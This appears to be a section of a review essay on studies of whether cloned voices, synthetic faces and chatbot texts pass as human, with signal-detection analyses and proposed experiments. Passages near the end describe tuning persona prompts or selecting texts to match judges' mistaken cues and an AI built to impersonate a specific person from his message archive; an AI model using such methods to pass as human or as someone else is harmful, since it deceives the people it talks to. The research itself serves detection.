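In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared cloned and generic synthetic voices with recordings of 40 real speakers. They used software from ElevenLabs to clone each speaker's voice from about four minutes of speech, and to make 40 generic voices matched to the speakers' sex and accent. Each voice read one sentence from a standard passage about rainbows.

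Three groups of 50 British listeners heard different mixtures of these voices. After learning that some of the voices were AI-generated, they rated how real each one sounded from 0 to 100. They then heard the recordings again and judged whether each voice was human or AI. The table gives the share of "human" verdicts, with the average realness rating in brackets.

| Voices in the mixture | Real voices | Clones | Generic voices |
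|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic | 81% (64) | – | 41% (45) |
| Real and clones | 62% (58) | 58% (57) | – |
| All three | 72% (64) | 70% (63) | 39% (47) |

For the group that heard only real voices and clones, the hit rate was 42 per cent and the false-alarm rate 38 per cent:

d' = z(42%) − z(38%) = −0.202 − (−0.305) = 0.10

The average of the listeners' individual d' values was also 0.10, with a margin of error from about −0.02 to 0.22. If these listeners had heard a clone and a real voice together, they would have picked the real one about 53 per cent of the time. They could therefore hardly tell clones from people, and if anything they judged the real voices human slightly more often, so the clones were not hyperreal. In the group that heard all three kinds, d' for clones was 0.13, small but reliably above zero.

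Generic voices were much easier to detect. Their d' was about 1.1 in the first group, calculated from the percentages, and about 0.9 in the third. The paper gives 2.93 for the third group, which doesn't fit its own percentages. The headline of Queen Mary University of London's statement about the study, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, is true only of the clones. In the statement, Lavan says that making the clones took "minimal expertise, only a few minutes of voice recordings, and almost no money".

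The real voices were the same 40 recordings throughout, but the share that listeners called human ranged from 62 to 81 per cent. It was higher when the recordings were heard with generic voices than with clones. The share of clones that listeners called human rose from 58 to 70 per cent when generic voices were added to the mix, although d' barely changed.

Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, and avoided real recordings with reading mistakes. Real speech normally includes breaths and hesitations, so this may have made the human voices harder to recognise as human.

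In a smaller study, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the openings of scam calls, half of them read by AI voices, and were right only 37.5 per cent of the time. That is below chance, but the researchers counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so someone who was unsure about every clip would have scored zero. Sensitivity, which measures how well listeners told AI voices from human ones, was about zero, so the low accuracy is no evidence of hyperrealism.

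### The same people judging faces and voices

Ivory and colleagues reused the real voices and clones from Lavan's study to test whether people who are good at spotting synthetic faces are also good at spotting synthetic voices. The 172 participants, aged 18 to 30, judged 40 faces and 40 voices. They saw each face for 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once. Nobody heard both a speaker and that speaker's clone.

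| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Real called real | 73.6% | 56.5% |
| Synthetic called real | 42.7% | 48.6% |
| d' | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The cloned voices, like the faces, were not hyperreal. The result for voices is close to Lavan's. Lavan's listeners had already heard each recording at least once before judging it, but this evidently didn't help them much.

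People who did well with faces did only slightly better than others with voices. The correlation was about 0.15, and chance alone would produce one at least this strong 5.3% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. Ivory and colleagues conclude that the two skills may be separate, and advise courts and police not to assume that an expert with faces is also an expert with voices.

The advice is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence that the skills are unrelated. Each person heard only 20 real voices and 20 clones, so luck strongly affects their d' and, by a rough calculation, could account for about three-quarters of the variation between people in the voice task. A true correlation of 0.4 could easily show up as 0.15. A longer test, or one with voices that are easier to tell apart, would provide better evidence.

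#### Confidence without insight

Participants were much less accurate with voices than with faces but about as confident, averaging 3.8 out of 5 for voices and 3.7 for faces. People who were confident in one task also tended to be confident in the other.

Ivory and colleagues tested whether confidence predicted accuracy by calculating the area under a curve like the one described earlier, this time using confidence ratings. Here the area measures how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones, and 0.5 means not at all. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. The voice figure is reliably below 0.5, which suggests that people were slightly more confident when wrong. But their average confidence about voices was slightly higher for correct answers (3.83) than for incorrect ones (3.74). Both differences are tiny, so confidence about a voice was almost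 useless for predicting whether the answer was right.

Participants also reported which features they had used. Those who relied more on inflection, the rise and fall of the voice, were more likely to call voices real, but they were no more accurate. Those who said they had listened for breathing were slightly more accurate, even though Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths. Some traces may have survived, but the link could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested each of eight features against two outcomes.

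### Clones that sounded better than their speakers

In some studies, synthetic voices did better than real ones. For *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) recorded 86 people in the United States whose first language was not English. They cloned each voice with ElevenLabs and two freely available systems, Chatterbox and XTTS. Then 177 listeners who spoke only English rated the originals and the clones, in random order, on five-point scales.

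On average, listeners rated the clones more human-like, more authoritative and warmer than the people they imitated. Warmth, for example, averaged 2.8 for the clones and 2.4 for the people. Listeners also said they would trust the clones more and feel more comfortable having an intimate conversation with them. The higher ratings appeared with all three systems.

The clones had also lost much of the speakers' accents. Listeners thought they sounded more like native speakers, and an accent classifier assigned every XTTS clone to a country such as the United States, Britain or Australia. The clones also sounded more alike. A program trained to recognise 43 of the speakers identified the speaker in 85 per cent of their real recordings, but a similar program trained on the clones managed only 53 per cent. Zhou and colleagues argue that "cloning" is a misleading name, because the systems also change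 how people speak.

They suggest that listeners associate sounding human with fluent, standard English. This could also explain why Lavan's clones had no such advantage. Nearly all her speakers had British or American accents, and the rest had Australian or Indian ones, so cloning had less of an accent to remove. Even among those voices, her British listeners judged British accents more real than American ones.

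#### Mindfulness exercises

In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025) asked 93 German listeners for verdicts as well as ratings. The listeners heard 30-second extracts from mindfulness exercises, some recorded by a professional actress for use with patients and others read by two ElevenLabs voices.

When the AI voices and the actress read the same therapist-written texts, listeners called the AI voices human slightly more often (by about 0.25 standard deviations) and rated them slightly more human-like (by about 0.32). The AI voices had a similar advantage when they read exercises that ChatGPT had written from detailed prompts. With exercises written from simpler prompts, neither difference was reliable.

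Of all the results in the voice studies here, these verdicts come closest to hyperrealism. But the actress was the only human speaker, and the researchers had chosen the AI voices from a catalogue that described them with words such as "calm" and "meditation". We can conclude that two well-chosen AI voices did slightly better than one actress, but not that AI voices in general sound more human than people. To test that, researchers would need many human speakers, some chosen as carefully as the AI voices.

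In a second experiment, another 50 listeners heard the same exercises in the two calm AI voices and in two excitable ones. They called the excitable voices human much less often, a difference of 0.87 standard deviations. Diel and colleagues think an excited voice seems wrong for a mindfulness exercise. But they didn't try the voices on a text that suits excitement, such as a football commentary, so the excitable voices may have been less convincing whatever they were reading.

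### Does "human-like" mean "human"?

Zhou and colleagues asked listeners whether each clip sounded "humanlike", a word they deliberately left ambiguous, rather than whether a person or a machine was speaking. A listener might take "humanlike" to mean "probably a person", or to mean warm, fluent or easy to listen to. A strong foreign accent could lower the rating even if the listener was sure the speaker was a person.

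Ratings and verdicts can agree closely. In a pilot study, Lavan and colleagues had some people rate how real each voice sounded and others rate it on a scale from "sounds AI-generated" to "sounds human". Everyone then gave verdicts. The correlations between the average results for each recording were all above 0.7. But the participants knew they were looking for AI, and they gave verdicts on recordings they had just rated, which may have encouraged consistency.

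Ratings of sound quality do not reliably show whether listeners think a voice is human. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, tested several systems on expressive, conversational speech. In a standard quality test, XTTS scored 76.6 out of 100 and the human recordings 74.8. But when listeners had to say whether each clip was human, they judged only 42 per cent of the XTTS clips to be human, compared with 71 per cent of the real ones. Clips from two commercial systems, ElevenLabs and PlayHT, were judged human about as often as the real voices, at about 70 and 71 per cent, which fits Lavan's result for clones.

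XTTS is one of the systems whose clones Zhou's listeners rated more human-like than the original speakers. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) played recordings of real meetings next to cloned versions and asked listeners which was real. Listeners chose the XTTS clone in 6 per cent of pairs, the Chatterbox clone in 9 per cent, and the clone from the best system, Qwen3-TTS, in 27 to 36 per cent, depending on the cloning method. The test had only three listeners, and the real recordings had background noise that the clones lacked. Still, listeners chose clones from two of Zhou's three systems far less often than the real recordings, so the higher "humanlike" ratings in Zhou's study are weak evidence of hyperrealism. Asking Zhou's listeners to judge each clip as real or cloned would show whether they also mistook the clones for people.

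People may also like a voice without finding it particularly human. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2026), actors improvised as customer-service staff, and stock voices from six commercial systems repeated their words. Listeners heard both versions over a simulated phone line. One group chose which sounded more like a real person, and picked the synthetic voice 19 per cent of the time. Another group chose which they would rather talk to, and picked the synthetic voice 36 per cent of the time. The most popular system was level with the actors on the second question, at 49 per cent.

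By the three-party formula, the 19 per cent corresponds to a d' of about 1.2, similar to Lavan's result for generic voices. Lavan's listeners rated the generic voices less real than human voices but slightly more trustworthy, which illustrates the difference between liking a voice and believing it is human.

Automatic scores can be even more misleading than ratings. Girard and colleagues tested three programs that developers use to predict how natural a voice will sound to listeners. All three scored the actors below every synthetic system.

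### Spoken conversation

The voices in these experiments all read from a script or a transcript. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to someone and reply aloud. Volunteers recorded short conversations with the systems in Chinese or English, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. The researchers put these recordings into an online game, along with conversations between people, and 397 players judged whether a particular speaker was human or a machine.

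The players judged recordings, so they couldn't ask a question, interrupt or test how quickly the machine replied. The person who talked to the machine knew what it was and tried to keep the conversation natural. Li and colleagues also evened out the pauses, left out many human conversations with interruptions and removed conversations in which a system said it was an AI. All this probably made the machines harder to spot than they would have been in a live call.

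Even so, none of the systems passed. Players took them for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system. They took real people for human 70 per cent of the time in Chinese and 87 per cent in English. In the earlier result with written transcripts, by contrast, readers called GPT-4 human more often than they did people. Raters who examined the spoken conversations in detail found the systems close to people in logic and memory, but worse at rhythm, stress and emotion. The systems also agreed, apologised and thanked people too readily. The systems tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

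Players were right 73 per cent of the time overall, but someone who always answered "machine" would have scored 67 per cent, because about two-thirds of the test conversations contained a machine. The players' d' of about 1.5 for the speech-to-speech systems is a better measure of their ability. They did worse on a third kind of recording, in which text-to-speech software performed both parts of a script, getting 64 per cent right.

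#### AI models as judges

Li and colleagues gave the same task to nine AI models that can process sound, four of which are shown in the table. The hits, false alarms, d' and c are calculated from the speech-to-speech and human conversations, while overall accuracy also includes the scripted ones.

| Judge | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 84% | 30% | 1.5 | −0.2 | 73% |
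| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 0.8 | −0.2 | 63% |
| SeaLLMs-Audio | 85% | 89% | −0.2 | −1.1 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 24% | 22% | 0.1 | 0.7 | 42% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 27% | 4% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 41% |

GPT-4o-Audio has the lowest accuracy in the table but the highest sensitivity of the four models. It labelled almost every speaker human, which lowered its accuracy because most of the speakers were machines. SeaLLMs-Audio did not measurably distinguish machines from people (its d' is compatible with zero), but it was right more than half the time because it usually labelled speakers as machines. Someone choosing an automatic judge by accuracy on this test would therefore have preferred SeaLLMs-Audio to GPT-4o-Audio.

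GPT-4o-Audio's sensitivity did not extend to the scripted conversations. It recognised only one of the 144 as synthetic, so moving its cut-off would probably not have made it a good judge of them.

Training made a much larger difference. Li and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni to score each conversation on 18 features, such as rhythm and emotional tone, and then to decide from those scores whether a machine was speaking. It was right 96 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent of the time on the scripted conversations, a kind its training had not included. The recordings therefore contained far more evidence of a machine than the human players had used.

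## Why an imitation can seem more human than a person

Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over real people, and they called StyleGAN faces real more often than photographs of real faces. Most cloned voices and the faces from some other generators had no such advantage. A good explanation has to account for both the successes and the failures.

Researchers have put forward three explanations, which make different predictions. The first is typicality, the idea that judges favour whatever lies near the average, and generators produce fewer unusual cases than real life does. The second is that judges compare a witness with their own expectations of a human and of an AI, and a machine may fit their idea of a human better than a person does. The third is that judges rely on mistaken cues, which don't distinguish people from machines, so anyone who knows the cues can supply them on purpose.

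| | Typicality | Expectations | Mistaken cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should win | The least unusual items | Items that fit judges' ideas of people or clash with their ideas of AI | Items with the features that judges trust |
| Same items, judges with different ideas | Little change | The winner can change | The winner can change |
| A generator with no special instructions or selection | Can still beat people | Depends on its usual style | Beats people only if it happens to show the trusted features |

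More than one of these explanations can be true. For instance, a judge may expect people to be average, and a mistaken cue is part of a mistaken expectation.

### Faces near the average

The typicality explanation comes from face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. The theory treats each face as a point in a space with many dimensions. Nobody knows exactly what these are, but the width of the nose could be one. The average face is at the centre, and most faces are close to it. People easily confuse these faces with each other and forget them, but also find them familiar and attractive. A face with a very long chin is further out, with few others nearby, and is easier to remember.

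Generators tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training data. Miller and colleagues therefore expected StyleGAN2's faces to lie closer to the centre than real ones, especially its White faces, since most of its training photographs showed White people. A common setting called the "truncation trick" strengthens this tendency. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a face, and unusual numbers often give a poor image. The truncation trick pulls such numbers towards the average, which improves the images but reduces their variety, as Ivory and Nightingale (2026) explain in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*.

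### How less variety could win

A small model, which nobody has fitted to data, illustrates why this might matter. Suppose people vary around an average on one feature with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the machine varies around the same average with a spread of s. The judge sees one person and one machine and takes whichever is closer to the average to be the human.

The machine wins when its distance from the average is the smaller of the two. If both vary along bell curves, this happens when the ratio of two independent standard bell-curve values is smaller in size than 1/s, which gives:

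machine's win rate = (2/π) × arctan(1/s)

| Machine's spread (s) | Machine's win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 0.45 | 73% |

A machine with the same average as people but a little under half their spread would match GPT-4.5's win rate. If the judge compared the two on several independent features, the machine would need less of an advantage on each. A spread of about 0.61 times the human spread would be enough with two features, and about 0.82 times with ten.

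When the machine varies less than people do, an item very close to the average is more likely to come from the machine. The judge in this model uses a rule that looks sensible but gets this backwards, treating closeness to the average as a sign that the item came from a person.

The lack of variety also becomes obvious in a large batch, when a believable character, such as an introverted 19-year-old who types "ngl", appears fifty times in a row. A machine with a spread of 0.5 beats people 70 per cent of the time on single items. But a judge who knew both spreads and saw ten items from one source could tell whether they came from the machine or a group of people about 93 per cent of the time.

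### What Miller's raters noticed

The model assumes that the machine's items are closer to the average and that judges prefer such items. Miller and colleagues tested both assumptions in a second experiment, using the White StyleGAN2 faces and photographs that their earlier judges had called human or AI. They recruited 610 new people, each of whom rated 100 faces on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or how much the face would stand out in a crowd. The researchers didn't mention AI and left out 44 people who guessed that some faces were synthetic.

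As the theory predicts, raters found the synthetic faces more average, familiar and attractive than the photographed ones, and less memorable. Miller and colleagues then compared these ratings with the earlier judges' judgments.

| How judges used the attribute | Synthetic faces, compared with photographs |
|---|---|
| Took it as a sign of a human, wrongly | Better proportioned, more familiar, less memorable |
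| Took it as a sign of AI, correctly | More attractive, more symmetrical, more consistently lit |
| Did not use it | More average; also different in image quality and expressiveness |

Facial proportions accounted for about 70 per cent of the combined effect of the three misread attributes. Judges also treated smooth skin as a strong sign of AI, but this made little difference because the synthetic faces were hardly any smoother than the real ones.

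These results only partly support the typicality explanation. Judges were more likely to call a face human if it was familiar or forgettable, as faces near the centre of face-space should be. But they were less likely to call attractive and symmetrical faces human, and those should lie near the centre too. Judges also didn't seem to use averageness itself, though this could be an artefact of the analysis. Familiarity and memorability depend partly on averageness, so a statistical model that includes all three may show no separate effect of averageness even if it influences judgements.

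The 14 attributes also leave a good deal of the hyperrealism effect unexplained, although Miller and colleagues write that they account for most of it. On the paper's scale, the effect was −0.41, and −0.22 remained after allowing for all the attributes. The misread attributes had a large influence, but the correctly read ones cancelled much of it.

Still, the ratings were enough to identify most of the synthetic faces. Miller and colleagues trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify faces from their average ratings alone. It was right 94 per cent of the time, identifying 93 of the 100 synthetic faces and 95 of the 100 photographs. That is a d' of about 3.1, compared with −0.49 for the judges. Unlike the judges, the program had learned from labelled faces and used ratings averaged over about 20 people. But those people didn't know that any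 of the faces were synthetic, so the differences must be visible to ordinary viewers who aren't looking for them.

### Does being average make a face look real?

Later studies have confirmed that synthetic faces are more average than real ones, but have found little sign that this makes ordinary viewers think they are real. Ivory and Nightingale measured 1,200 faces: 400 photographs, 400 from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Software located 478 points on each face. They calculated an average real face for each combination of gender and race, then measured how far each face was from its group's average.

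The StyleGAN2 faces were about 13 per cent closer to the average face than the photographs were, and the Firefly faces were about 11 per cent closer. By a rough calculation from the published averages, a judge who always chose the more average face would pick a StyleGAN2 face over a photograph about 64 per cent of the time.

Real judges don't seem to choose this way. If averageness made faces look real, then the closer a face was to the average, the more often people would misjudge it if it was synthetic, and the less often if it was a photograph. Ivory and Nightingale looked for these trends in verdicts from an earlier experiment, dividing the faces into 24 groups by source, gender and race. They found no statistically significant trend in any group.

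An analysis with only 50 faces in each group could easily miss a weak link between averageness and accuracy, and there may be one. In all eight StyleGAN2 groups, judges were slightly less accurate about the more average faces. Accuracy fell by an average of about three percentage points for each standard deviation of averageness, and the eight results together are probably not due to chance. But the StyleGAN2 faces were only about half a standard deviation more average than the photographs, so this would add roughly one and a half points to the share of synthetic faces called real, compared with a gap of 15 points between synthetic faces and photographs in Miller's experiment with judges.

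The 478 points capture the shape of a face but not its skin, hair or expression as a whole, so a face may be average by this measure without looking average. Ivory and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their participants rated photographs as slightly less distinctive than Firefly faces (3.05 out of 5, compared with 3.18), although Firefly faces from the same collection are closer to the average in shape. The participants also called the photographs real more often, which fits the idea that people trust faces that *look* typical. However, they rated each face just after judging whether it was real, so that judgement may have influenced the rating.

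*Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) measured averageness with neural networks trained to recognise faces, and again found that the synthetic faces were closer to average. It compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated volunteers. The super-recognisers were more likely to call a face AI if it was close to average. This is the opposite of what typicality predicts, but it is the correct way to use the cue. The volunteers showed no such pattern. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they relied heavily on age instead, wrongly assuming that older-looking faces were real.

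The volunteers are not an ideal test, because they were right 50.7 per cent of the time and so showed no hyperrealism to explain. A more ordinary sample scored about 15 points lower than the super-recognisers, who were right 57.3 per cent of the time. It would be most informative to know how that ordinary sample used averageness.

Evidence from memory also gives the typicality explanation mixed support. If synthetic faces are more average, people should find them harder to remember. Sulimani and colleagues report that participants recognised synthetic faces better than photographs, though not when both faces in a pair were synthetic.

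The effect of typicality might still depend on each judge's experience. Ivory and colleagues suggest that synthetic faces may seem hyperreal only when they match the faces a judge is used to, such as White faces for White Americans. But Miller and colleagues reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data and found no reliable difference between White and non-White judges in how they judged White faces.

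### Fitting the judge's idea of a person

Jones and Bergen explain GPT-4.5's success by what its judges expected. They argue that a Turing test measures how well a witness's behaviour matches the judge's idea of a human, or how poorly it matches the judge's idea of an AI. A machine can therefore seem more human than a person either by acting as judges expect people to act or by not acting as they expect an AI to.

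ELIZA won some of its games in the second way, by seeming unlike a chatbot. Its conversation is far from the human average, so typicality can't explain why some judges picked it over a person. One of them wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." These judges expected modern chatbots to be polite and eager to help, and ELIZA was neither. Even so, most judges picked the person over ELIZA.

Changes over time also suggest that judges rely on their expectations of what AI writing looks like. In 2022 people took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, but by 2025 some San Diego judges took them as a sign of a human. People's grammar can't have changed much in three years, but their experience of AI writing had. If judges preferred whatever was closest to the human average, they should have interpreted the same mistakes the same way both times.

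The expectation account can fit almost any result, which is its weakness. Whichever witness wins, someone can say afterwards that it matched what the judges expected. To test the account, researchers have to measure judges' expectations before the game. Jones and Bergen inferred those expectations from the reasons judges gave afterwards, but people are not always aware of what influenced their judgments.

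Jones and Bergen also argue that the machines can't have won through superficial tricks alone, such as slang and missing punctuation, because a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than the person beside it. This argument doesn't quite work, because a machine could win mainly by using slang if judges give slang great weight and the uncoached human witnesses use little of it.

### Texts chosen to fit people's mistakes

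*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, by Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman, showed that someone can deliberately exploit the mistaken cues judges use to tell human writing from AI writing. Across six experiments, 4,600 people judged self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings.

In the first three experiments, people were right only 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Paying them for correct answers or telling them after each answer whether they were right made no real difference. But they agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would produce, so they weren't guessing at random. People who agree but are no more accurate than chance must share some wrong ideas, such as the belief that mentioning family is a sign of a human.

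Jakesch and colleagues then trained programs to predict whether people would think a human wrote a text. The programs were right only about 58 per cent of the time. The researchers generated new AI texts, used the programs to select the ones people were most likely to think were human-written, and showed those texts to new judges.

| Text | Called human | d' compared with human texts |
|---|---|---|
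| Written by people | 51.7% | – |
| Ordinary AI texts | 51.6% | 0.00 |
| AI texts selected to fit the cues | 65.7% | −0.36 |

People couldn't tell the language model's texts from human ones. Selecting among those texts, without improving the model's writing, was enough to produce a set that people judged human more often than texts written by humans. In the job-application setting, people called 71 per cent of the selected texts human.

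This is the best evidence for any of the three explanations, because the researchers identified the cues first, predicted which texts would seem most human and tested the prediction on new people. But they did not select the human texts in the same way. If they had used the programs to select the most believable texts by people, those might also have scored about 66 per cent. The experiment therefore shows that selected AI texts seem more human than unselected texts by people. This is much like comparing GPT-4.5 with its persona to people without one.

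### From faces to conversation

Miller and colleagues suggest that generators' bias towards common patterns may extend to text. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a review, offers some support, describing how language models favour the most common responses over rarer ones that are equally valid. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that this isn't inevitable. Depending on the model and the data, a model's answers can also vary more than the human ones it is meant to match.

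The same paper cites evidence that people who rate answers for AI training favour those to which a language model assigns a higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. They seem to prefer typical answers, but preferring an answer is different from believing that a person wrote it.

Voices lie somewhere in between. Lavan and colleagues describe a proposal that a voice sounds natural when it is close to a prototypical human voice. This proposal could explain why listeners gave higher "humanlike" ratings to clones that had lost their speakers' foreign accents. The proposal also fits the lack of hyperrealism in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, whose participants found real and cloned voices equally distinctive.

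Typicality is harder to apply to a live conversation. A photograph stays the same whoever looks at it, but a judge in a chat chooses what to ask and may type a string of random letters, to which nobody knows the average human reply. There is also no single agreed average for the whole conversation. A typical chat between students differs from one between forty-year-olds, and both differ from the formal prose in a model's training data.

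The San Diego results also fit the typicality explanation poorly. The 19-year-old persona was much closer to the average student than to the average Prolific worker, so if judges preferred witnesses close to the average of their own group, GPT-4.5 should have done better among students. It did slightly worse, although the comparison is imperfect because the students were better at detecting every machine.

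GPT-4.5 also lost most of its games without the persona, which told it to be introverted and use slang. This suggests that a language model's natural tendency towards common responses isn't enough to make it seem human. Typicality could still explain the wins with the persona if the prompt moved the model from the average style of a chatbot to the average style of a human chat. To find out, we would need to measure human chats and see whether the persona was close to their average or only to how judges imagined people chat.

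Expectations and mistaken cues therefore seem more promising than typicality as explanations for the results in conversation. Jakesch's texts were not conversations either, but the findings about them are easier to extend to conversation. Someone who writes a persona prompt can ask for the features that judges trust, just as Jakesch and colleagues selected texts for those features, and can keep revising the prompt until judges are convinced.

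### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers would first need to measure how people chat and how judges think they chat. They could collect several hundred human conversations, record features such as reply length and slang, and ask a separate group to estimate them. Suppose that people average eight words per reply but judges believe they average four. Ordinary people would then play against three versions of the same model:

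| Machine's replies | Typicality predicts | Expectations predict |
|---|---|---|
| Average eight words, as varied as people's | About 50% wins | About 50% wins |
| Average eight words, half as varied | More than 50% | No advantage |
| Average four words, as varied as people's | Less than 50% | More than 50% |

The versions would have to differ on several features, because reply length alone might have little effect. About 385 games per version would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between win rates of 50 and 60 per cent.

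The four-word machine would also win if judges relied on mistaken cues, so another test is needed to separate those cues from broader expectations. Software could remove the apostrophes from the messages of one witness, either the human or the machine, chosen at random. If missing apostrophes alone persuade judges, they should help the human as much as the machine, however the witness otherwise writes. If judges compare the witness with a whole picture of a person, missing apostrophes should help a witness who writes casually but do little for one who writes formally.

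Editing both witnesses would also let the researchers change how human a witness seems without changing who or what it is. This deals with a problem that *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) raises about faces, whose true origin usually varies with the origin people attribute to them.

Finally, the researchers could tell a random half of the judges how long people's replies really are. If the four-word machine had been winning because judges held a false belief about reply length, its lead should shrink among those who were told. A machine that wins by being less varied than people should keep its lead in both groups.

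## What this implies for detecting AI impersonation

Someone who gets a suspicious message can ask whether a human wrote it, or whether it came from the person it seems to come from. Most of the experiments so far tested the first question. The second usually matters more to a bank clerk or a worried parent, and its answer can differ from the first. A human fraudster can pretend to be your sister. If your sister has a chatbot write her birthday greetings, the text is correctly judged to be AI-written, although nobody is impersonating her.

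### Imitating one particular person

Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test identity. An interrogator chats in a shared room with a target, who behaves naturally, and an impersonator, who pretends to be the target. All three know each other. They have up to ten minutes to plan something together, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and then the interrogator says which one is the target.

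Ten groups of three people who knew each other well first played without any AI. Interrogators found the right person in only 17 of 30 games, which could easily be luck. In the other 13, the targets failed to prove who they were, even though they were typing honestly to someone who knew them.

The researchers then built an imitation of the paper's lead author. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, without further training, and gave it his personality test results, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. During the game, a search program added relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years. The software also delayed its replies and displayed them at typing speed.

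Twenty of the author's friends, who had known him for six and a half years on average, served as interrogators or rival impersonators. Nobody told them that an AI was taking part.

| Game | Interrogators' choice | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target against a human impersonator | The target, 17 of 30 (57%) | 39–73% |
| AI against a friend, both imitating the author | The AI, 7 of 10 (70%) | 40–89% |
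| The author against the AI | The author, 13 of 20 (65%) | 43–82% |

None of these results differs reliably from chance. The last one gives a d' of about 0.54 by the three-party formula, but the interval runs from about −0.25 to 1.3, so the friends may have been fairly good at telling the author from his imitation or unable to do it. The author also had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him seem less like himself.

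We learn more from the friends' comments than from the scores. Several thought the imitation overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and the same greeting, "Yo bruh", three times. It also didn't object when someone called it incompetent, though the real author would have. One interrogator recognised the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but missed the reference. Even so, only six of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI, and only when the researchers asked afterwards.

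The rules barred interrogators from asking personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what they had given the target for a birthday, because these would have made the game too easy. Someone who doubts a real message can ask such questions. A correct answer is less convincing if the impostor can search the target's messages, though, and such access is becoming common. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, OpenAI released a plugin in August 2026 that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages, so an intruder with control of such an account could look up the birthday present.

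### Matching a voice to a speaker

A voice used to be good evidence of identity. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) tested how reliable it is now. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs, using only two recordings of each person. They played 304 listeners pairs of clips in which the voices said different things, and asked whether both came from the same person. They did not mention that some voices were artificial.

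| Pair of clips | Typical (median) listener's "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two recordings of one person | 100% |
| A person and that person's clone | 83% |
| Two people with similar voices | 11% |

If we treat these medians as rates, listeners are about nine times as likely to say "same person" when they hear the true speaker as when they hear another person with a similar voice. They are only 1.2 times as likely to say it for the true speaker as for a clone. Recognising a voice therefore still helps rule out an ordinary stranger, but it provides almost no help in ruling out a clone.

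The listeners had never met these speakers, and the clips lasted about five seconds on average. Someone who knows the speaker's voice well, such as a parent, might do better. Longer clips would not necessarily help, because listeners were more likely to say "same person" when clips were longer, at least when the results for true speakers and clones are combined. The finding is also disputed. Ivory and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen, Pell and Jiang, which concluded that listeners do not easily take a speaker and a clone for the same person.

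In the study by Barrington and colleagues, another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67 per cent of the real voices and 61 per cent of the clones. This gives a d' of about 0.72, well above the 0.10 in the study by Lavan and colleagues, perhaps because the clones in that study were based on about four minutes of speech. But these 300 listeners had heard labelled examples and knew what they were looking for, and they still judged nearly four in ten clones to be real.

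### Why "it felt human" is weak evidence

The feeling that someone is human is useful evidence that they are only if real people produce it more often than machines do. In the San Diego games, GPT-4.5 with the persona produced it more often than people did. The feeling is therefore a reason for slightly more suspicion when the alternative to a person is a machine like that, though it would be good evidence of a person if the alternative were ELIZA. Someone who gets a message from a stranger doesn't know which kind of machine might have sent it, so they can't tell how to interpret the feeling.

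Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona were wrong more often when they were confident, and confidence barely predicted accuracy when people judged voices. In the Personal Imitation Game, confidence was associated with accuracy, but interrogators who chose the wrong person still put their chance of being right at 72 per cent on average.

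Finding a face trustworthy can also mislead people about whether it is real. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a study led by the psychologist Alexis McGuire, in which people rated the trustworthiness of faces from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 4.03, faces from a GAN 4.36 and faces from a newer diffusion model 4.70, even though other participants had found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN ones. A vague unease about a face doesn't help either, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*.

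Everyday experience is unlikely to correct these impressions. People rarely find out about the fakes they miss, so they can easily come to believe that they catch most of them.

### Asking more people

If judges make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge when each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate when each is right less than half the time. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

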